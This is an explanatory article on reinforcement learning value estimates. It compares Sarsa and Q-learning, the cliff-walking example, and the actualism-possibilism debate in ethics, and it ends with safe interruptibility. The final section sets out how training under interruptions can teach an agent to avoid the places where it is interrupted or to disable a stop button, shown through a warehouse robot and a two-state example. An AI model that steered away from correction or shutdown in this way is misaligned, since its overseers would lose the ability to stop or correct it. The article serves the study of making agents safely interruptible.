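# How an agent's expectation of its own failures enters its value estimates and affects its response to correction

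## What is a value estimate, and how do an agent's own mistakes get into it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act in its environment. Most such agents estimate the value of each situation, which usually means the reward they can expect to collect from that point on. That reward depends on how the agent behaves. If it tends to make mistakes in a certain kind of situation, an accurate estimate there will be low, even where a more competent agent would do very well. The estimate can also be low because a person is likely to step in and stop the agent.

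An agent that expects to fail may avoid hard tasks or the people who would interrupt or correct it, or it may become readier to accept correction. The question is when each of these happens. Any answer has to distinguish the agent's own future failures from other people's corrections, because both can lower its value estimate.

### Rewards, returns and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, which is the information about the environment that it can use to decide, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes a new state. The probabilities of each outcome depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for picking an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, so π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action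 a in state s.

An agent that chased only the next reward would do badly at anything that takes patience, so the quantity it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that connects the engineering of safe learning with neuroscience, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

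G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. If γ is 1, the reward adds 10 no matter when it arrives.

A value is an expected return. There are two kinds, depending on how the agent is assumed to act later. The on-policy value V^π(s) is the return expected from state s if the agent follows its actual policy π, mistakes included. The optimal value V*(s) is the return expected if the agent makes the best available choice every time. Each has a counterpart for actions. Q^π(s, a) is the return expected if the agent takes action a in state s, even if π would have chosen differently, and then follows π. Q*(s, a) is the return expected if it takes a and then makes the best available choice every time. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines V* as the highest value that any policy can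 reach and restates an older result that a single policy reaches it in every state.

The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Values therefore obey recursive equations, which carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write s′ for the next state and E for the expected value over the environment's randomness. For the on-policy values:

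V^π(s) = the average of Q^π(s, a), with each action a weighted by π(a|s)

Q^π(s, a) = E( r + γ · V^π(s′) )

And for the optimal values:

V*(s) = the maximum of Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Q*(s, a) = E( r + γ · V*(s′) )

The two pairs match except that one has an average where the other has a maximum. Mistakes enter through the average, which includes the low value of every poor action the policy sometimes takes, weighted by how often the agent takes it. The recursion then carries the loss back to every earlier state from which the agent might reach the state where it makes the mistake.

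The effect can be large. In one example, an agent moves one cell at a time on a five-by-five board, with γ at 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Leaving one particular cell in the top row gives a reward of 10 and always puts the agent on the bottom row. If the agent moves at random, that cell has a value of 8.8, which is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent often bumps into the edge while it is near the bottom row. If the agent moves perfectly on the same board, the cell's value is 24.4, because the agent walks straight back up and collects the 10 again every five moves.

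### How Sarsa and Q-learning estimate values

An agent rarely has the probabilities it would need to solve these equations, so it estimates values from experience. It could average the returns that follow each visit to a state, but then it would have to wait for the end of every run before learning anything. The common alternative is bootstrapping, which means updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. Two classic algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both work this way. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The updates are:

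Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · Q(s′, a′) )

Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, b) over all actions b )

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new observation moves the old estimate. In Sarsa, which is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, whichever one the agent actually takes. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) writes both algorithms as one update containing a function that can be varied. The update is Sarsa if the function leaves the next action's value unchanged, and Q-learning if it takes the maximum.

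This one term separates on-policy from off-policy learning in the textbook classification. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is following, while off-policy learning estimates the value of some other behaviour, usually the best one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, classes Sarsa as on-policy and Q-learning as off-policy. Mahajan and Seymour explain that a Q-learning agent's estimates refer to a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, even if the agent picks its actual actions at random, with better ones more likely.

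Q-learning's estimates approach Q* if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, shrinks its learning rate on a suitable schedule, and keeps trying every action in every state. This holds even if the agent acts badly in the meantime. Sarsa's estimates track the value of the current policy, so they approach Q* only if that policy settles into always taking the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning tends to overestimate values when it has little data, because it uses the maximum of noisy estimates. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0, for example, the largest of their ten estimates will usually be above 0.

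### The two doors

A small example shows why that term matters. An agent must choose between two doors. The easy door gives a reward of 4 and ends the run. The hard door gives no reward itself but leads to a room where the right choice gives a reward of 10 and a wrong one gives 0. In the room, the agent chooses correctly 30% of the time, for reasons we leave open for now. We set γ to 1 so that delay doesn't affect the values.

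The room's on-policy value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Its optimal value is 10. The Bellman equations pass these figures back to the fork unchanged:

| | Optimal value | On-policy value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The room | 10 | 3 |
| Hard door | 10 | 3 |
| Easy door | 4 | 4 |
| Door with the higher value | Hard | Easy |

The two algorithms reach these figures by updating the estimate differently. Suppose the agent has learned that the right choice in the room is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, and that its current estimate for the hard door is 5, with α at 0.1. It goes through the door and then errs. Sarsa uses the value of the wrong choice, 0, and the estimate drops to 4.5. If the agent had chosen correctly, the estimate would have risen to 5.5. Over many visits the falls outnumber the rises until the estimate hovers around 3. Q-learning uses the maximum, 10, on every visit, so the estimate rises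 to 5.5 after this visit whether or not the agent errs, and keeps rising towards 10.

If the agent succeeds with probability p, the hard door has an on-policy value of 10p, which exceeds the easy door's value of 4 when p is above 40%. Discounting raises this threshold because the reward in the room comes one step later than the easy door's. With γ at 0.9, the threshold is about 44%. An agent whose success rate is near the threshold can switch doors after a modest change in competence. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would choose the hard door under either kind of value.

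An agent that succeeds 30% of the time is correct to value the room at 3. This differs from self-pessimism, where an agent values states as if its later choices will be worse than they will be.

The distance between the two values of a state, V*(s) minus V^π(s), is its optimality gap: the reward the agent can expect to lose from there through its own poor choices. For the room it is 7. The literature also uses a similar phrase, "suboptimality gap", for something narrower. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* defines that as V*(s) minus Q*(s, a), which is what the agent loses by taking one particular action once and choosing perfectly ever after. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) sets out how the two are related, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Take the optimality gap of a state and split off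 the loss from the very next action:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = ( V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ) + E( V*(s′) − V^π(s′) )

The remaining term on the right is the optimality gap of the next state, which can be split in the same way. Repeating this until the end of the task shows that the optimality gap equals the expected sum of the losses from each action the policy will take.

In the doors example, an agent that takes the hard door loses nothing at the fork, since a perfect agent would go the same way. In the room it loses 10 on 70% of visits, so its total expected loss is 7. If it takes the easy door, it loses 6 at the fork, the difference between 10 and 4, and nothing afterwards. The easy door is a mistake by the standard of perfect play, but an agent that succeeds 30% of the time in the room loses less by taking it. Theorists call the sum of these losses over repeated runs regret. After 100 runs, the expected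 regret would be 700 for always taking the hard door and 600 for always taking the easy one.

### Three sources of expected loss

The agent might choose rightly only 30% of the time because it explores at random, because it lacks skill, or because someone else overrides its actions. Any of these can lower an on-policy estimate. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers them all by adding to the Markov decision process a function that gives the probability of each action being the one carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The actions the policy specifies make up the virtual policy, and the actions that actually happen make up the empirical policy. The paper's examples include exploration noise, defects in a robot's motors, errors from compressing a policy to fit limited hardware, and a supervisor who steps in. These cases can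 be treated alike when computing a value, since rewards depend only on what happens, but they differ greatly over the course of learning.

Most learning agents deliberately explore by sometimes acting at random, because an agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover that another was better. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, the agent picks uniformly among all actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If the room offers two choices and ε is 0.1, an agent that has learned the right choice still makes the wrong one 5% of the time, and the room's value is 9.5. The designer can reduce this loss by lowering ε as learning proceeds. If ε falls to zero slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action, Sarsa's estimates converge to the optimal values.

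An agent that lacks skill picks poorly even when it is not exploring. The room might hold a puzzle that the agent has not yet learned to solve, even though it can see everything it needs. Practice normally shrinks the loss from these mistakes, provided the agent keeps entering the room. A faulty motor affects the estimate in much the same way, but practice may not help much.

The difference between Sarsa and Q-learning also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose the room has ten buttons, of which three win on any given visit, and a sign on the wall shows which three. For an agent that cannot read the sign, each button gives a reward of 10 on about 30% of presses, so the agent estimates each button's value at about 3. The largest of the ten estimates is also about 3 once the noise has averaged out, so Q-learning passes back roughly the same value to the hard door as Sarsa does. The optimal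 value of the room is still 10, because the sign is part of the state and a better policy would use it. The maximum in Q-learning therefore keeps a mistake from lowering the value estimate only where the agent's own estimates already rank the right action above the wrong one. This is the case when the agent explores, because it knows the better action and passes it over, but not when it is ignorant of the better action, so an off-policy learner that has not yet mastered a task can undervalue it too.

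Overrides from outside the agent can also lower the room's value. Suppose the agent's own policy would choose the winning button 60% of the time, but a supervisor blocks half of those choices, perhaps because the button starts a machine that is sometimes unsafe to run and the reward doesn't account for that. The agent now collects the 10 on 30% of visits, so the room's value is again 3. Perfect play would bring 10, the virtual policy would bring 6 if nobody intervened, and the empirical policy brings 3. The agent's own poor choices therefore account for 4 points of the loss, and correction accounts for the other 3. Langlois and Everitt show that when the virtual and empirical policies differ, the Bellman equation for on-policy values can take its next action from either one, so the room's on-policy value could be 6 or 3, depending on which policy an algorithm uses.

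An agent makes fewer mistakes as it learns, but overrides do not always become rarer. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent blunders, a more skilful agent will be interrupted less often. But if the supervisor acts for reasons that the reward leaves out, as with the unsafe machine, the agent can become perfect at the puzzle and still lose half of its winnings. The problem of safe interruptibility is whether training under such interruptions changes how the agent eventually behaves when it is not interrupted.

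An override can also raise the estimate. The agent that chooses correctly 30% of the time would succeed 65% of the time if a supervisor caught half of its wrong choices and replaced them with the right one. The room's value would then be 6.5, which is enough to make the hard door the better choice. Whether correction raises or lowers a value estimate therefore depends on whether the supervisor's interventions tend to add or remove reward.

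At the fork, the agent compares only the two estimates, 3 and 4. It chooses the same door whether the 3 comes from its own mistakes or from a supervisor's veto.

### Agents that plan

Some agents can choose a door without a stored value estimate for the room. Mahajan and Seymour describe a spectrum from model-free methods, which learn directly from trial and error, to model-based methods. A model-based agent learns how the environment responds to actions and what rewards follow, then uses this model to simulate possible futures before acting. They compare this contrast to the one psychologists draw between habitual and goal-directed behaviour.

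At the fork, a model-based planner can simulate going through the hard door and making the right choice, which yields 10, or going through the easy door, which yields 4. Its past failures in the room don't affect the calculation, because the simulated future contains only good choices. An agent that judges states directly doesn't run this simulation, so its estimate has to summarise everything that usually follows a state. For an on-policy learner, that includes its own usual behaviour.

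Planning alone does not guarantee the higher figure. Some planning methods simulate a fixed policy after the first action and average the results. If that policy is the agent's own habitual one, the simulated visits to the room succeed 30% of the time and the hard door gets a value of 3. Search depth also matters. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, so a backgammon program cannot search every line of play to the end. It looks a few moves ahead and uses stored value estimates for the positions where the search stops. A planner at the fork that looked only one step ahead would stop at the entrance to the room and use the value it had learned for that position, which would be 3 if the learning was on-policy. Many practical systems combine search and stored values in this way, and the agent's expected mistakes can then enter through the values used where the search stops.

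*A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (Byrnes, 2021) argues for early work on AGI safety from a threat model in which the dangerous system is a planner of this kind, a misaligned model-based reinforcement learning agent. If such an agent plans far enough ahead and simulates only good choices, it has no on-policy estimate to deter it from a hard task.

But a planner that assumes it will choose well can still make mistakes when it acts. If it goes through the hard door because its simulation gave 10, and then errs on 70% of visits, it gets 3 on average, whereas the easy door would have given it 4.

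## Should an agent count its own expected mistakes when it chooses?

An agent that takes the easy door because it expects to make a mistake in the room gives up a reward of 10 that it could have had by choosing well. Whether it should reason this way is partly a mathematical question about learning, which computer scientists have answered for simple cases, and partly a question about what counts as an option, which philosophers have argued over since the 1970s.

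### Cliff walking

The classic example is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent must get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right, and all the cells between the two corners are a cliff. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, the agent can move in four directions, each move brings a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Stepping into the cliff brings a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses 4 rows and 12 columns, which makes the cliff ten cells long, and sets ε at 0.1. The agent therefore moves at random 10% of the time, or 2.5% for each direction.

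The shortest route goes one step up, eleven steps right along the edge of the cliff and one step down. It takes 13 moves, so its return is −13. Q-learning settles on this route, while Sarsa settles on a longer one through the upper part of the grid. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, explains that Sarsa's estimates include the occasional random step over the edge, which lowers the values of cells near the cliff. During learning, Sarsa collects more reward per run than Q-learning, even though Q-learning finds the route that would be best for an agent that never took random steps.

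On 11 of the edge route's 13 moves, a single random action can make the agent fall: the first move, since the cliff begins immediately to the right of the start, and the ten moves from the cells directly above the cliff. If we ignore random moves that only cause detours, the chance of falling on the way is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. Because a fall sends the agent back to try again, it falls about 0.32 times per run on average and loses about 32 points, on top of the 13 for the moves. A route one row higher takes 15 moves, but once the agent has left the start it falls only if it makes two wrong moves in quick succession, so the two extra moves save nearly 30 points.

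The edge route is better only if the agent explores very little. Each of its ten exposed moves has an ε/4 chance of losing 100 points, so the expected loss is about 250ε. This is less than the 2 points lost to the longer route's extra moves when ε is under about 0.8%.

### When the two methods agree

The disagreement disappears if exploration fades slowly enough. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that Sarsa converges to the optimal values and an optimal policy under two main conditions. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state, and its probability of taking anything but the highest-rated action must shrink to zero. A Q-learning agent that explores this way also converges to an optimal policy.

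An agent can meet both conditions, although they are in tension, by setting ε in each state to c/n, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and n is the number of times it has visited that state. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action, though it explores less and less often. If ε were c/n² instead, the sum would be finite, and the agent might abandon a good action forever after a few unlucky tries.

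The proof treats Sarsa's update as Q-learning's update with an extra term in the target:

γ · ( Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, b) over all actions b )

This term is zero when the agent takes its highest-rated action and negative otherwise. It is the effect of the agent's own exploration on the estimate, and it goes to zero as exploration does. On the cliff, both algorithms would then end up on the edge route.

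Exploration often doesn't fade, because designers may want an agent that can still adapt if its environment changes. For a family of exploration rules that includes ε-greedy with a constant ε, Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa finds the best policy open to an agent that must keep exploring in that way. Q-learning in general does not. In their three-state example, with a γ of 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, so the order reverses. The difference is tiny in this example but large on the cliff. The reversal also appears in the whisky gridworld, a test in which one cell makes the agent's later moves mostly random.

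An agent that is certain to keep making random errors collects more reward if it counts them when it chooses. But the proof requires the learning rate to shrink to zero, so the agent eventually loses reward to exploration from which it can no longer learn anything. Singh and colleagues call this "somewhat self-contradictory".

Their theorems also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Large systems use neural networks, which share parameters between states and may be unable to represent the right action everywhere. Suppose an agent in the cliff example can't distinguish the cell above the goal from the cell to its left, which is above the cliff, so it has to choose the same action in both. If it chooses to step down, the edge route ends in a fall every time. If it instead takes the detour along an upper row and down the last column, then of the two cells it enters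 only the one above the goal, where stepping down is right. The detour is therefore better for this agent even if it never explores.

Lack of skill can last too, as it does for an agent that never learns to read the sign in the ten-button room.

The two algorithms disagree about whether to count slips that come from the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent at the cliff never explores, but wind pushes it in a random direction on 10% of its moves. Even the best policy has to allow for the wind, because it is part of the environment, so Q-learning would now avoid the edge as well. The agent would slip exactly as often as before, and V* would include the resulting falls only because the slips no longer come from the agent's own choices.

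### Professor Procrastinate

Two camps in moral philosophy disagree about the same line between an agent and its circumstances. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter set out the best-known case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), adapting an earlier one by Holly Smith. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a friend's book. He would write a better review than anyone else, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, and having no review is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. Baker says in *Knowing Yourself* that the professor has a vice, not a compulsion, so he is free to write the review.

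Actualists hold that he should decline, because an agent should judge each option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do afterward. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. In such cases, according to PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics*, doing the thing well is best, not doing it is second best and doing it badly is worst, and the agent would in fact do it badly. The choice between the two doors has the same structure, with rewards of 10, 4 and 0, except that the agent there fails 70% of the time and the professor always fails.

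Actualists and possibilists can agree on every fact about what the professor can do and what he will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they disagree about which of the things he can do are relevant options when he decides.

Actualists mainly appeal to consequences. Possibilists say the professor ought to accept, but if he does, he brings about the worst outcome, and they would say the same however terrible that outcome was. A friend who knew his habits would tell him to decline. The philosopher Christopher Woodard makes a similar point with a case about self-interest. Smith is afraid of flying and won't board the plane even if she buys a ticket. It would be best for her to buy the ticket and fly, but it seems foolish to say that she should therefore buy it.

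Possibilists reply that there are two kinds of obligation, unconditional and conditional. Smith ought to buy the ticket and fly, but given that she won't fly, she ought not to buy it. As for the friend, Fred Feldman argues that an adviser should give whatever advice leads to the best result, even if the advice is false. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and he ought to turn right, they should tell him to turn left. These replies keep possibilism consistent, but someone who knows how they will behave has to act on the conditional obligation, which gives the same advice as actualism.

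The main objection to actualism is that it lets people use their own vices as excuses. Baker adapts a case about Sarah, who is in the control room of a power plant. She can prevent an explosion that would kill everyone by briefly holding down a lever. But there is a spider on the lever, and although she is free to hold on, she would give up and run. If she presses the alarm instead, half the people will survive. According to actualism, she should press the alarm. Baker objects that Sarah can't justify letting half of her co-workers die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

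Jackson and Pargetter accept part of this. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) points out, they separate evaluating options from selecting which options to compare. The professor ought to decline if he compares accepting with declining, but he ought to accept and write if he compares whole courses of action. Although he can't do both, he can still do everything he ought to do. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they observe that if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write after accepting. The obligation to decline would then lapse.

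This answer has two drawbacks. It requires Jackson and Pargetter to deny that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. It also gives the professor two instructions and may not settle which one he should follow.

### Securitism

Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross developed different versions of a middle position called securitism. On this view, what an agent should do depends on which of its later acts are under its control now. If the professor could form an intention today that would carry him through to writing the review, he should form it and accept. If he would put the work off no matter what he intended today, he should treat that as a fixed fact and decline. Portmore adds that the attitudes involved must be reasonable. If someone could ensure that they ate a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing their life depended on it, eating that dinner doesn't count as under their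 control.

Critics think securitism stays too close to actualism, and *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes it as a new form of that view. Under securitism, a person whose bad habits are strong enough to defeat every intention they could form now still escapes the obligation. Sarah, for example, should press the alarm if no resolution she could make now would keep her hand on the lever.

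That objection is about blame and excuses, and it is much weaker when the only aim is to collect reward. The securitist test gives sensible results in that case. If the agent at the two doors errs only because it explores, and it can decide at the fork to stop exploring once inside, it should value the room at 10. If it errs because it can't solve the puzzle, no decision at the fork will help, and it should value the room at 3.

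### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists met a similar problem when studying people whose preferences change over time. The economist Robert Strotz analysed it in the 1950s, and the standard illustration is Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, compares how two sailors would see the decision. A naive sailor thinks his only choice is between passing near the island and arriving early, or avoiding it and arriving late, so he passes near. A sophisticated sailor sees that passing near leads to a further choice, between sailing on and staying to listen, and that nobody who has heard the singing has ever had the willpower to leave, so he avoids the island. Hammond called this the "potential addict" case in a 1976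 paper.

The sophisticated sailor plans backwards. He predicts what he would do at the last choice, works out what that makes the earlier options worth, and then decides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, sophisticated Ulysses (the Roman name for Odysseus) gives a probability of zero to sailing home if nobody restrains him. The on-policy Bellman equations have the same form, but they use the agent's actual action probabilities instead of a prediction. A sophisticated sailor can also find a better option than the detour. Odysseus has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. Removing his own later choice raises the value of the route, because he hears the singing and still gets home.

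Under resolute choice, which Edward McClennen and others defend, an agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if departing from it later looks more attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) applies this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before it is time to drink, so by then you have no reason to drink. A sophisticated agent foresees this and so can't form the intention. A resolute agent forms it, gets the money and drinks. McClennen considers drinking rational, but others think this conclusion shows a flaw in his theory.

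People don't seem to follow the sophisticated pattern often. *Decision Theory* assumes that rational agents do, but *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute (slightly more were naive) and very few were sophisticated.

Another objection to resoluteness is that an agent may not be able to trust its future self to keep to the plan. Ulysses can resolve to sail past the Sirens, but their singing will change what he wants. Resolve also doesn't make up for a lack of skill, since firmly intending to press the winning button doesn't help an agent find it.

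### Matching the positions to V* and V^π

The positions line up roughly with the two kinds of value:

| Position | Later choices it assumes | Nearest value | Door at a 30% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibilism, naive choice | The best the agent could make | V* | Hard |
| Actualism, sophisticated choice | Those the agent would in fact make | V^π | Easy |
| Securitism | The best that a present intention would bring about | From V^π up to V* | Depends on why the agent errs |
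| Resolute choice | Those in the plan that looks best now | V*, if the agent can keep to the plan | Hard, if resolve would prevent the errors |

Possibilism matches V* only loosely. Baker notes that possibilists and actualists both treat the agent's skills and talents, and other people's behaviour, as part of the situation. They disagree only about whether to treat the agent's own will that way. V* ignores limits on the agent's skill because it assumes the best possible policy. A possibilist could agree that an agent unable to read the sign should value the ten-button room at 3, although V* for that room is 10.

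Corrections come from other people, and under both actualism and possibilism an agent should take other people's likely behaviour into account. If an editor is likely to cancel the review, for example, Professor Procrastinate should allow for that. A possibilist who told an agent to disregard its own expected mistakes would still tell it to count a supervisor's expected veto. The dispute between the two views therefore gives no reason to leave expected corrections out of a value estimate. Any such reason would have to come from what the designers want the agent to do.

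Sophisticated choice also differs from on-policy learning in the kind of failure the agent expects. The Sirens change what Odysseus wants, so if he stayed on the island, he would be doing what he then preferred. A learning agent that presses the wrong button still has the same reward function, so it has failed by its own standard. Restraining it would not help unless someone else then pressed the right button.

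The two values are easy to confuse, as Hammond's proposal for decisions too complex to analyse in full shows. Wherever the analysis stops, the decision-maker inserts an estimate of V*, the value of the remaining decisions if they were fully analysed and made optimally. But someone who can't analyse the later choices now may also make them badly when they arrive, in which case V^π would be the more accurate forecast. Hammond expects the decision-maker to think again at each step, with fewer possibilities left to consider, which should narrow the gap between V* and V^π but won't necessarily close it.

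The match fails most seriously because a learning agent changes with practice. V^π assumes that the agent will keep following its present policy. Actualism evaluates the hard door by what would actually happen if the agent took it, which may include getting better at the puzzle. Possibilism can also miss the effect of a choice on later conduct. In Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson's example, Apathetic Andy can either play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and either way he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. Playing and then giving is as good as reading and then giving, so possibilism permits the games. But Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer first, so under actualism he should read.

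Suppose that each visit to the room raises the agent's success rate by one percentage point, from 30% up to a ceiling of 90%. The room's on-policy value on the first visit is 3, so an agent that relies on this figure takes the easy door and gets no practice. If it always took the hard door, it would earn less than 4 on average on each of the first ten visits, but after 21 visits its expected total would match the easy door's. Over 100 visits it would collect 717 on average, against 400 from the easy door. An agent that will meet the doors only ten times should still take the easy one, because it would earn 40 there and only 34.5 on average in the room.

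## Why can interruptions during training teach an agent to avoid them?

An agent that only maximizes reward should take expected corrections into account, but its designers may prefer that it didn't. If they sometimes have to stop a robot during training, they don't want it to learn to avoid the places where they stop it, or to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, defined this problem formally and proved that some learning algorithms avoid it in the long run. Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button" for dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call that description misleading because an off switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

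### The warehouse robot

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 because that task is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. The average reward for each attempt to carry a box is therefore 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and going outside also takes a step, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

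The reward function was correct, and nobody penalised the robot for going out. But the robot learned the right behaviour for a different task, in which carrying a box fails half the time.

Deleting every run that contains an interruption would work in the warehouse, because only the dry trips would be left in the data. It fails when people interrupt an agent in situations that are bad in themselves, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example. One action is worth γ/2. Another leads to a state where the good outcome is worth 2/3 but the average over all outcomes is 1/3, so this action is worth γ/3. If a person interrupts every time the bad outcome occurs, and those runs are deleted, only the good outcome remains in the data. The second action then appears to be worth 2γ/3, so the agent chooses it, which also makes interruptions more likely.

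Designers could instead pause the learning whenever someone presses the button. But *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the agent still collects less reward in total if the pause also ends the run.

### Interruption as a change in the agent

Orseau and Armstrong propose that the robot should temporarily switch to a different policy, instead of being stopped by an outside force. It then walks back inside as if it had decided to. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

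- The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for each history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. It could be 1 when an operator presses a button, or when a sensor detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- The probability θ is the chance that the agent complies when I is 1. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy π^INT chooses the agent's actions while the interruption lasts. It might make the robot step back from the cliff.

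Together they turn the agent's own policy π, called the base policy, into an interruptible policy. For an action a after a history h:

INT^θ(π)(a|h) = θ · I(h) · π^INT(a|h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a|h)

If the operator presses the button and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with 90% probability and its base policy otherwise. θ does not measure how often people press the button. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I are part of the agent, not its environment.

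This changes what the robot learns from an interruption. In the original version, its data records that it tried to carry a box and half the time ended up inside with nothing. Any algorithm that learns from this data, including Q-learning, will lower its estimate for carrying boxes. In the new version, the data records that the robot walked inside and got nothing, as always happens when it walks inside, so its estimate for carrying boxes doesn't change. The wind at the cliff had the opposite effect, because Q-learning began to count the random slips once they came from the environment.

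The results below therefore apply only if the interruption is an action that the agent could have chosen and the learning algorithm records that action. They don't cover a person picking the robot up. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) make a similar distinction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test environments. In one of their tests, an interruption forces the agent to stay where it is until the run ends, but they say that Q-learning is safely interruptible when the interruption overrides the agent's action instead.

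Modelling interruptions this way corrects the estimate for carrying a box, but the estimate for going outside may still include the expected walk back in.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to eventually act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Their test is to suppose that all interruptions end for good at some point in training, and then consider the base policy's optimality gap, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy from the situation the agent has reached.

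A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as training goes on,

where h is the history that the agent produces while people are interrupting it. There is also a weak version, in which only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero. An agent can meet the weak version and still make serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

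Both versions describe the agent's behaviour only in the limit, so interruptions can distort it for any finite length of time. Neither version depends on how much reward the agent collects while people are still interrupting it. Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that an agent that maximises that reward can fail the test.

### The two-state example

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.5 starts in state s₁. If it takes action b there, it gets a reward of 0.9 and stays in s₁. If it takes action a, it gets a reward of 1 and moves to s₂, where a earns another 1 and b earns 0. People interrupt the agent only in s₂, by telling it to take b, and it complies with probability θ.

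Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. Staying in s₁ and always taking b is worth 0.9 times that, or 1.8.

With interruptions, an agent that prefers *a* still gets its first reward of 1. It gets the second reward, which is discounted by half, only with probability 1 − θ. Later rewards would add at most 0.5, even if no further interruptions reduced them. The total is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 · (1 − θ) + 0.5, or 2 − θ/2.

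| | No interruptions | θ = 0.5 | θ close to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always prefer a | 2 | At most 1.75 | At most about 1.5 |
| Stay in s₁ and take b | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Staying put is better whenever θ is above 0.4, and perhaps at lower values too, since the formula gives only an upper limit for a. The definition requires θ to rise to 1, so every permitted sequence eventually passes 0.4. From then on, the policy that collects the most reward under interruption always takes b. Its optimality gap is 0.2 at every step, so it fails even the weak version of the test.

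This agent never enters s₂, so nobody interrupts it. To behave this way, it needs only an accurate estimate of the reward it would collect in s₂, not a concept of interruption or a dislike of the operator. If the interruption policy earned more than the agent's own policy, the same reasoning would lead it to seek interruptions.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Suppose an agent has already learned the optimal values in this example. In s₁, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1.9, which is 0.9 now plus half of the 2 the agent can collect afterwards. In s₂, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. The agent takes a in s₁, and in s₂ the operator makes it take b. The learning rate α is 0.1.

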